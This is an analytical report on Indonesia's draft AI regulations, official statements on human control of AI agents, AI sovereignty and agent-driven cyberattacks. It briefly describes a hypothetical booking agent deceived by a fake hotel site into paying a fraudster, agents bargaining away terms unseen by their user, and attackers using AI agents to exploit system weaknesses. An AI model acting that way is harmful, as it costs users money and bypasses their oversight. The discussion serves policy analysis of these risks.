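There are two draft regulations, and they will stay separate unless the State Secretariat merges them before signature. Each has its own title and numbered articles, which is better evidence than the inconsistent accounts from officials and reporters. In September 2025 Edwin described two drafts, one for the roadmap and one for safety and security, in VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations* (2025). Nine days later Antara News reported that the two documents would go into a single regulation, and in January 2026 RRI's *Indonesia Moves Toward National AI Regulation* (2026) also described one. The Jakarta Post reported in June 2026 that the ministry had submitted two drafts.

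### The ethics draft of 27 January 2026

The ethics draft covers the government, people who use AI, and a broad group of businesses: data providers, developers, companies that provide or operate AI systems, and "sector actors", who use AI in fields such as health or finance. It builds on the principles in the 2023 circular, according to Makarim's *Limiting the Unlimited* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The main addition is risk-based regulation, meaning rules whose duties grow with the harm that a system could do. A lawyers' summary on Mondaq gives the three classes:

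| Risk class | What falls into it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Uses that threaten users' safety and human rights | Live face recognition that tracks people in public without a legal basis; scoring citizens to decide their access to services |
| High | Systems that use specific personal data, or that may significantly affect rights, safety, jobs, health, education, policing or access to finance | Systems that use medical, biometric, genetic, criminal, children's or personal financial data |
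| Low | Systems that pose little or no threat to rights or public safety | A chatbot that gives office hours; product recommendations in an online shop |

The word "unacceptable" suggests a ban, but the summary cites no article that prohibits or penalises these uses. The face recognition example would also not cover a police programme with a legal basis.

The high-risk class is very wide. It would include a budgeting app that reads a customer's bank balance, because the app uses personal financial data, even if its advice is harmless. Duties that suit a loan-approval system could be excessive for such an app. BSA's complaint about the risk categories is therefore at least plausible, and the experts in Kuniawan's report also found the definitions unclear.

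The lawyers say that companies may need bias tests, human oversight (a person who can review, correct or stop an AI system's decision and who answers for it), audit trails and incident response plans for high-risk systems. They present this list as advice on what stronger governance could involve, not as the wording of the draft regulation. Kurniawan reports two firmer elements, a duty to label AI-generated content and safeguards that vary with risk. According to *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems* (Kurniawan, 2026), officials said in August that the framework would require human oversight for higher-risk applications. The text may have become stricter on this point after January, or the officials may have described it more firmly than the lawyers did.

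Ministries, agencies and sector actors would have to monitor how well organisations apply the ethics rules. The draft provides four means of doing so:

- Companies assess their own systems for bias, privacy, accountability and social risks.
- The relevant ministry or agency receives complaints about ethics violations and may pass them to the company concerned.
- Ministries report regularly on AI in their own sectors.
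- A ministry builds a single monitoring system, for which the draft sets no technical requirements.

The draft exempts AI use from monitoring when it involves sensitive matters of national defence and security or non-commercial research and testing. It also allows the communications ministry to set up a National AI Ethics Forum. Ministries, agencies and sector actors would have up to two years to prepare. If the regulation took effect in December 2026, they would have until December 2028, five years after the circular.

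The draft creates no licences and no full system of sanctions. A company that does a poor self-assessment would mainly risk a complaint, and the ministry's follow-up would depend on other laws. In September 2026, civil society groups were still proposing changes to the incident-reporting rules in EngageMedia's *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA* (2026).

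An earlier version, from 2025, is closer to Nezar's interest in local values. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, two lawyers at Anggraeni and Partners, write that ministries would bring social justice and national unity into AI algorithms. Both values come from Pancasila. It is unclear how an engineer would build national unity into an algorithm, and a ministry could cite national unity to justify acting against misinformation or against criticism.

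### The roadmap draft for 2026 to 2029

Most of the roadmap draft concerns the development of AI, but Article 9 would also create a national task force to coordinate policy. Under the communications minister, the task force would monitor the roadmap, prevent ministries from issuing overlapping rules and align technical standards. Its members would include other ministries, academics, associations and civil society, according to a separate analysis by Fitrianggraeni and Putri.

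The financing would come from public-private partnerships and a "Sovereign AI Fund". Danantara, the state investment agency, would lead the financing with the investment ministry. Investors in strategic projects would have to include plans for training local talent. At Bletchley in 2023, Nezar had asked global companies to work with local industry, and this requirement is closer to his proposals there than anything in the ethics circular is. But it would apply only to those investors, and would not oblige a foreign chatbot company with users but no investments in Indonesia to share its technology.

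A "fast track" covers systems to predict food prices, screen patients for tuberculosis and detect hoaxes. The draft also calls for changes to school and university curricula and for AI-based worker training, with Indonesian experts abroad as mentors.

In June 2026 Meutya called the regulations "a broad umbrella", according to Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026). They would set priorities in ten fields, from food security and health to the creative economy, and other ministries would write the detailed rules for their own sectors. Edwin told businesses that month that the regulation was "not about compliance, it is an enabler". He cited a study in which about 80 per cent of Indonesians had used AI but its contribution to productivity had reached only about 13 per cent. His description of the regulation fits the roadmap better than the ethics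 draft, much of which is about compliance.

### How fast, and with what penalties

Calls for faster regulation grew after 11 July 2025, when the ministry launched an AI centre with the American companies Nvidia and Cisco. *Slow regulation raises concerns over Indonesia's AI push* (Suhenda, 2025) reported warnings that the government was quick to promote AI but slow to protect its users. Nezar said the centre would put the roadmap into practice, although the roadmap was not yet a regulation.

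His main argument against haste is that officials should not regulate "in a reactionary way" while hospitals, schools and banks are still working out how to use the technology. He explained in VOI's *Nezar Patria* that the government therefore starts with principles that apply across all sectors and leaves the details until later. On 30 October 2026 he added that the government needed to map developments first so that its approach would not become "overly burdensome".

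This is a good argument for writing general rules, but a weaker one for waiting. Principles such as transparency and accountability do not depend on which AI product comes next, so the government could issue them early and revise the sector rules as the technology changes. In July 2025, Nezar himself cited the speed of change as a reason to regulate. The ethics draft goes beyond principles, though, and its high-risk class did merit careful consultation because a badly drawn one could impose costs on thousands of companies.

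Delay also hurts businesses and public bodies. Khalisha (2026) reports in *Businesses seek AI regulatory clarity as caution hampers investment* that some technology companies avoid using data that identifies people in their AI models, at some loss of efficiency, because they are unsure what the rules will require. In October 2025 Meutya advised public bodies not to use AI until they had internal rules, which they were to write after the roadmap came out. An agency that followed her advice literally could have been waiting for more than a year.

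Business groups generally want clear rules with few prescriptive duties. Torres and Llewellyn (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a single framework but asked for duties proportionate to risk and continued talks with industry. Ismail Fahmi, founder of the Indonesian social media analysis service Drone Emprit, supported risk-based rules in January 2026 and warned that uniform reporting duties could hold back local startups.

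In September 2025 Hammam Riza, the chairman of KORIKA, which had helped with the drafting, said the government should not hurry into "hard law" and should make fuller use of existing rules before creating new penalties. Heru Sutadi, who heads the Indonesian ICT Institute, agreed the following month that penalties for misuse would have to come from existing laws, such as those on electronic transactions and personal data, but he wanted a dedicated AI law.

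Hammam's advice works only if the existing laws are effective. As of October 2025, three years after parliament passed the personal data law, the government had not issued the law's implementing regulations or set up the supervisory body it requires. A company that misused personal data in an AI system might therefore break the law without facing the regulator meant to enforce it. Heru's alternative would take longer, but only a law could create criminal penalties for the misuse of AI. In *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (September 2026), The Jakarta Post's editorial board called reliance on executive orders and decrees alone "fundamentally insufficient".

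On 17 November Dave Laksono, a deputy chair of parliament's Commission I, which oversees communications, proposed an AI bill for the 2027 list of legislative priorities. He said Indonesia still had no such rules and was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore (Putra, 2026, *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*). His commission was still busy with bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting, and it left the decision on urgency to parliament's legislation body. Bob Hasan, who chairs that body, said the AI bill could join the short-term list only if it had an academic draft, the study that sets out the case for a new law. Without one, he thought it belonged on the medium-term list.

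## 2026: human control over AI agents, and AI capacity at home

While the two draft regulations waited for President Prabowo's signature, Nezar spent much of 2026 arguing that people must stay in control of AI. By August he was applying this argument to AI agents. He also wanted Indonesia to build more of its own AI capacity. Both aims require people with AI skills, and a country short of them has to find enough both to build the systems and to supervise them.

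### Human control, from March to August

On 30 March Nezar told an Asia-Europe Meeting human rights seminar in Yogyakarta that "human-in-the-loop" should be the main standard for AI, especially in public services, security and the digital economy. He said people must be able to "intervene, correct, and be accountable for the results", according to RRI's *Indonesia Prepares for Human Control as the Primary Standard for AI Governance* (2026). RRI's *Indonesia Champions Human-Centric AI Governance at International ASEM Forum* (2026) reports that he wanted other countries to adopt the standard too.

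Engineers often use the term more strictly, for a system that cannot act until a person approves. Someone who can "intervene" and "correct" might only be watching the system, or checking its records the next day. The difference matters far more for an agent with access to a bank account than for a chatbot that drafts letters. Nezar's reported remarks in Yogyakarta fit either meaning.

He also said that Indonesia had established ten principles of AI governance. The 2023 ethics circular has nine, so he was presumably referring to a later draft that was not yet in force.

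On 25 May Nezar spoke at the Indonesia AI Safety Virtual Engagement. He cited the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts compiled with the support of over 30 countries, including Indonesia. The Bletchley summit had started this series of reports. Nezar said the new report confirmed that AI raised serious questions, and the challenges he listed included disinformation and the concentration of technological power. His reported remarks at Bletchley had not mentioned the concentration of power.

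He said safety "must be part of the foundation of AI development itself", according to the translation in RRI's *Indonesia Stresses Responsible AI for Democracy, Public Safety* (2026). RRI uses AI "security" where ANTARA uses "safety", probably because the Indonesian word *keamanan* can mean both. Security usually means protection against attackers, while safety also covers harm a system does without being attacked. Either way, making it part of the foundation would be expensive for developers, who would have to test systems before release and hold back those that failed. Nezar called for public AI literacy, shared standards and continuing dialogue, but did not propose a test or a threshold.

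His speech at a conference on 6 August, which Kurniawan reported, was more precise. The argument runs as follows:

1. Generative AI produces text, images or recommendations, and a person can check them before acting on them.
2. An agent takes the action itself, so a mistake has already had its effect by the time anyone notices. Nezar said it was no longer "a typo you can edit".
3. Rules that deal only with content are therefore not enough. They must also cover the decisions that AI systems make.

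The first two steps are too neat. People often use generated text without checking it, and some actions are easy to reverse, such as a hotel booking with free cancellation. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, also warn that nobody can simply take back an agent's wrong outputs, but two of their three examples, advice to patients and legal documents, are text. The key question is whether someone can still undo the harm, and the answer does not depend on whether the system wrote something or did something. Nezar's conclusion still holds, because agents will make many more decisions that nobody has checked first. It was not entirely new, because the 2023 circular had already told organisations not to let AI make decisions on matters that concern humanity.

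### The promised duties and the January draft

In August Nezar described duties that the presidential regulation would contain. Many of them go beyond the ethics draft of 27 January, as the lawyers' summary on Mondaq describes it:

| Duty promised in August | January draft |
|---|---|
| Meaningful human oversight of systems that affect the public | Appears only in the lawyers' advice on high-risk systems |
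| Explainable and auditable algorithms | Appears only in the same advice, as explainability measures and audit trails |
| Risk assessment of high-risk systems from the design stage | Partly: the draft has risk classes and company self-assessments, but the summary gives no timing |
| Disclosures about the model, and notice to users | Not in the summary |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Not in the summary |
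| Attention to Indonesia's social and cultural context | Partly: self-assessments may cover social risks |
| Extra safeguards in healthcare and finance | Partly: ministries report on their own sectors, and use of health or personal financial data makes a system high-risk |

Some of these gaps may only reflect what the summary leaves out, or may have closed in later revisions.

### A wrong payment

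Nezar gave his own example of an agent on 10 September (Prayoga, 2026, *Agentic AI Bisa Ambil Keputusan Sendiri, Wamen Komdigi Nezar Ingatkan Kendali Manusia*). Besides recommending a destination, the agent chooses the tickets, books a place to stay, deals with the service providers and pays. He said people who give AI this authority must set clear limits on it. Such agents were reaching consumers by November, when Jawa Pos reported that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent shop for its user.

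Suppose a woman in Jakarta asks an agent to book two nights in Yogyakarta for no more than 3 million rupiah. The agent finds a fraudulent copy of a hotel's website and pays the fraudster 3 million rupiah. Under the January draft, the agent would probably count as high-risk because it uses her personal financial data. The August duties would then apply to it in full.

Human oversight could stop the payment only if she has to approve it first and can see who will receive the money. A record she reads the next morning comes too late. Approval also works less well the more often she has to give it, because someone who has confirmed twenty correct payments in a row may well confirm the twenty-first without reading it.

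A risk assessment at the design stage would probably prevent more. A developer who had thought about fake websites could let the agent pay only verified businesses, or make it wait an hour before paying anyone new. The assessment would not help against fraud the developer had not foreseen.

Explainable and auditable algorithms help mainly after the money has gone. An audit trail could show which page the agent read and whether it checked the name on the account. The woman would need that record to make a claim, and the developer would need it to fix the fault. Records are more useful here than explanations, because a language model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong.

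If the developer disclosed how often the agent makes mistakes, she might set a lower spending limit. A notice that she is dealing with AI would give her no new information, since she chose the agent herself. Labels on AI-generated content would not help either, because a payment is not content and a fraudster would not label a fake website.

None of these duties determines whether the loss falls on the woman, the developer, the company that runs the agent or the bank. In August, Nezar asked how to hold AI accountable for actions that go wrong, and answered that people keep "ultimate accountability". He did not say which of the several people involved in a case like this would be accountable.

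Hacker and Holweg (2026), scholars at the European University Viadrina and the University of Oxford, propose more specific limits through a "traffic light" system in which an agent's authority depends on the risk of the task. In this case the agent might compare hotels freely and pay familiar businesses up to a fixed sum, but have to ask before paying an unknown account. That would at least have made the woman look at the payment. They also want a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. In Indonesia this would probably have to wait for the comprehensive AI law that, according to Kurniawan, the government intends to draft after the presidential regulation.

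In September Nezar also mentioned a harder case, in which AI systems deal with each other without a person involved at each step. If the hotel also used an agent, the two agents could agree on the price and cancellation terms within seconds. The woman could still approve the final payment, but she might not know what her agent had conceded.

### The cyberattack warnings of November

On 8 November the National Cyber and Crypto Agency (BSSN), responsible for protecting digital infrastructure, issued a security advisory. Komdigi followed the next day with three letters to users of the national data centre and the government cloud, the officials who manage government domain names, and all public-sector operators of electronic systems. It asked them to strengthen security, monitor their networks, check for vulnerabilities and prepare to handle incidents.

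*Komdigi dan BSSN Siapkan Langkah Atasi Lonjakan Serangan Siber* (Almira, 2026) reports that Nezar told a press conference on 10 November that the cyberattacks were happening worldwide, that attackers were using agentic AI, and that Indonesia had to prepare for this new kind of attack. He also said that protecting digital infrastructure was BSSN's field and that Komdigi was waiting for BSSN to tell it what to do. BSSN was running simulations to strengthen the infrastructure.

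Nezar described a threat that was already under way, but the same day the ministry said the potential attacks on government sites were unverified. Winduajie (2026) reports in *Komdigi Terbitkan Surat Imbauan Waspada Ancaman Siber, Minta Instansi Pemerintah Perketat Keamanan* that Aries Kusdaryono, the Komdigi director who spoke about the letters, said officials still could not ignore the risk. The ministry warned of floods of traffic that block a service, defaced websites, hijacked domain names, phishing and false information, all of which attackers were using long before AI agents existed.

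Almira also cites a count of about 1.6 million "cyber threat activities" in Indonesia in 24 hours, including about 761,000 aimed at banking, finance and insurance. Counts of this kind usually include automated scans that achieve nothing, and this one does not show how many attacks succeeded or whether AI agents carried out any of them.

Better evidence that attackers use agents comes from abroad. Switzerland confirmed its first five such attacks in November, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also described incidents in which agents found and exploited weaknesses in organisations' internet-facing systems in quick succession. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes its finding that none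 of the weaknesses was new and that the agents used common tools. But attackers could now work faster, more persistently and at low cost.

So Nezar was right about agents, and "new model of attack" is a fair description if it refers to speed and cost. The British finding also supports the ordinary advice in Komdigi's letters, because fixing known weaknesses leaves an agent less to exploit, though organisations now have less time to fix them.

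BSSN's head, Nugroho Sulistyo Budi, also made the connection in late October, when he called for closer cooperation between Southeast Asia and Japan on cyber threats because of agentic AI, according to Setyadi (2026), in *Hadapi Ancaman Siber, BSSN Bangun Kolaborasi Asean-Jepang*. But Nezar had already spoken about the two draft presidential regulations at an event in July. The drafts were meant to anticipate risks including automated cyberattacks, according to GovInsider's *Indonesia seeks control over global AI supply chain through critical minerals*.

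The promise of new rules was vaguer than the warning. On 12 November CNN Indonesia reported in a headline that Komdigi was preparing regulation against attacks by AI agents, but the summary below it mentioned only cooperation with BSSN. The ministry may have meant the draft ethics regulation. That would be a weak defence, because criminals would ignore its self-assessments and Indonesia's electronic transactions law already makes breaking into a computer system a crime. Rules could do more by requiring companies that sell agents to detect and block misuse, or by setting security standards for the organisations that attackers target.

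### The case for AI sovereignty

Nezar bases his case for AI sovereignty on a mismatch between Indonesia's use of AI and its capacity. Citing his ministry's data, he said on 14 July that more than 90 per cent of Indonesia's internet users had adopted AI and that only India had more users. But on 11 June he had acknowledged that Indonesia was among the "laggards" in AI skills. This is the lowest of four groups in a 2025 report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, below practitioners, creators and leaders, according to VOI's *Still Lagging, Wamenkomdigi Nezar Reveals Indonesia's Challenge to Become AI Leader*.

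He proposed building Indonesia's AI capacity in five stages: availability, affordability, awareness, ability and agency. The government would first make AI accessible and affordable through infrastructure and data governance, then teach people to understand it. In the last two stages, the state, businesses and other organisations would develop AI to suit their own needs. "Agency" here means people's capacity to act, not AI agents.

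Nezar does not think Indonesia has to build the most advanced AI. In July he said the country could not compete directly with the United States and China, which dominate computing capacity and the best models. Republika's *Wamenkomdigi* (2026) lists local models, computing infrastructure and digital talent as the foundations of the government's plan. In October the ministry added an agenda for digital sovereignty that included mapping infrastructure and aligning regulations, according to BeritaSatu's *4 Agenda Kemenkomdigi Perkuat Kedaulatan Digital Indonesia*.

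He explained the aim most clearly at the Merdeka AI Summit in November, which Prayoga reported. He said sovereignty required Indonesia to have enough bargaining power to set its own priorities, rules and limits, but not to make everything itself or refuse foreign partners. He warned of lock-in, where a customer cannot afford to leave a supplier after building its systems around the supplier's product, and of a "kill switch" that would let a supplier cut off the service.

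Nezar also distinguished data sovereignty from AI sovereignty. A hospital in Surabaya could keep every patient record on a server in Indonesia and still depend on an American company's model to analyse them. If the company raised its price or withdrew the model, the hospital would have its data but not the analysis. This is a good argument against treating data centres as the whole solution, but it does not show that Indonesia must train its own models. The hospital could download an open model from abroad and run it on local computers. No supplier could switch that off remotely, though the hospital would still need computing capacity and people to maintain the system. Open models also carry a risk, since the British agency found attackers using cheap ones.

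### Minerals and skills

Nezar's argument about critical minerals is less convincing. He said in July that power in the technology industry belongs to countries that control a "choke point", a step in the supply chain that others cannot do without. His examples were Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, whose machines print the circuits on those chips. He hoped Indonesia could find its own choke point by processing nickel, silica sand and indium. In May he had also named cobalt and rare earths, according to President University's *Deputy Minister Nezar Patria Discusses Indonesia's AI Opportunities and Challenges* (2026).

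Indonesia is the world's largest nickel producer, but most nickel goes into stainless steel and batteries, and chips need very little. Silica sand is common but hard to purify. Nezar described indium as a by-product of nickel processing, but most of the world's supply comes from zinc processing. Taiwan and ASML are also hard to replace because of their engineers' expertise rather than access to minerals.

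A story Nezar told at the same event illustrates this point better than his list of minerals. At a semiconductor factory in Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, he asked a worker whether the fine gold wire that connects the chips came from Indonesia. It came from Japan. When he asked which parts were made in Indonesia, the worker said none were. Nezar concluded that Indonesia had neglected the upstream part of the industry. But Indonesia already mines gold. It lacked the technology and licences to manufacture the wire.

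His argument about talent is stronger. He pointed out that Chinese developers had got around American chip restrictions with more efficient algorithms, and said Indonesia should train people to develop models and optimise algorithms, since AI could already do basic programming. In November he urged Indonesian technology companies to do their own research instead of only distributing foreign products. His reported list of skills omits testing and auditing AI systems, although his own plans for human oversight depend on them.

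### Where adoption and oversight conflict

Nezar usually says that innovation and responsibility go together. This is often true of low-risk systems, which need little supervision. In August he argued that uniform regulation would burden low-risk systems and protect people too little from high-risk ones, which is a sound reason to vary duties by risk.

The conflict appears in high-risk work, where the time AI saves is often the time a person would have spent checking. For example, the draft roadmap fast-tracks tuberculosis screening, which is high-risk under the ethics draft because it uses health data. Suppose a system reads 1,000 chest X-rays a day and a doctor needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take more than 33 hours of doctors' time a day. If the doctor checks only the 100 scans the system marks as suspicious, the work takes less than three and a half hours,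 but nobody looks for cases the system missed among the other 900.

A sensible compromise would be to check all the suspicious scans and a random sample of the rest, and to test the system thoroughly beforehand. The government has not yet published the wording that will determine whether this counts as "meaningful" oversight. If a doctor must approve every result, the system will be of little use in a district with few doctors, but a rule that requires only a yearly review will do little for patients.

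Strict oversight could also weaken sovereignty. A large foreign company can spread the cost of audits and risk assessments over customers in many countries, but an Indonesian start-up cannot. Exempting local companies would be a poor solution, because a faulty medical system does the same harm wherever its developer is based. The government could instead pay for shared testing facilities, which would lower costs for small companies and train some of the auditors Indonesia needs.

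### Prabowo's remarks in November

President Prabowo used similar language at two summits in November. *Di KTT ASEAN-Jepang, Prabowo Tekankan AI Harus dalam Kendali Manusia* (Putra, 2026) reports that he told leaders from Southeast Asia and Japan in Manila on 17 November that AI must remain under "real and effective" human control. Two days later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, he said developing countries must not be only consumers of technology. He asked for access to AI, skills and research, and for a say in how the technology develops, according to *Prabowo Minta Negara Berkembang Tak Cuma jadi Konsumen AI, Dorong Akses Ristek* (Prayoga, 2026).

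Nezar had been making both points for months, but the president did not necessarily take them from him. Diplomats have discussed "meaningful human control" in talks on autonomous weapons since the 2010s, and leaders of developing countries often object to their countries being mere markets for foreign technology. The foreign ministry or the president's staff could easily have supplied the wording. The remarks suggest that Prabowo has no objection in principle to the central idea of the ethics draft on his desk.
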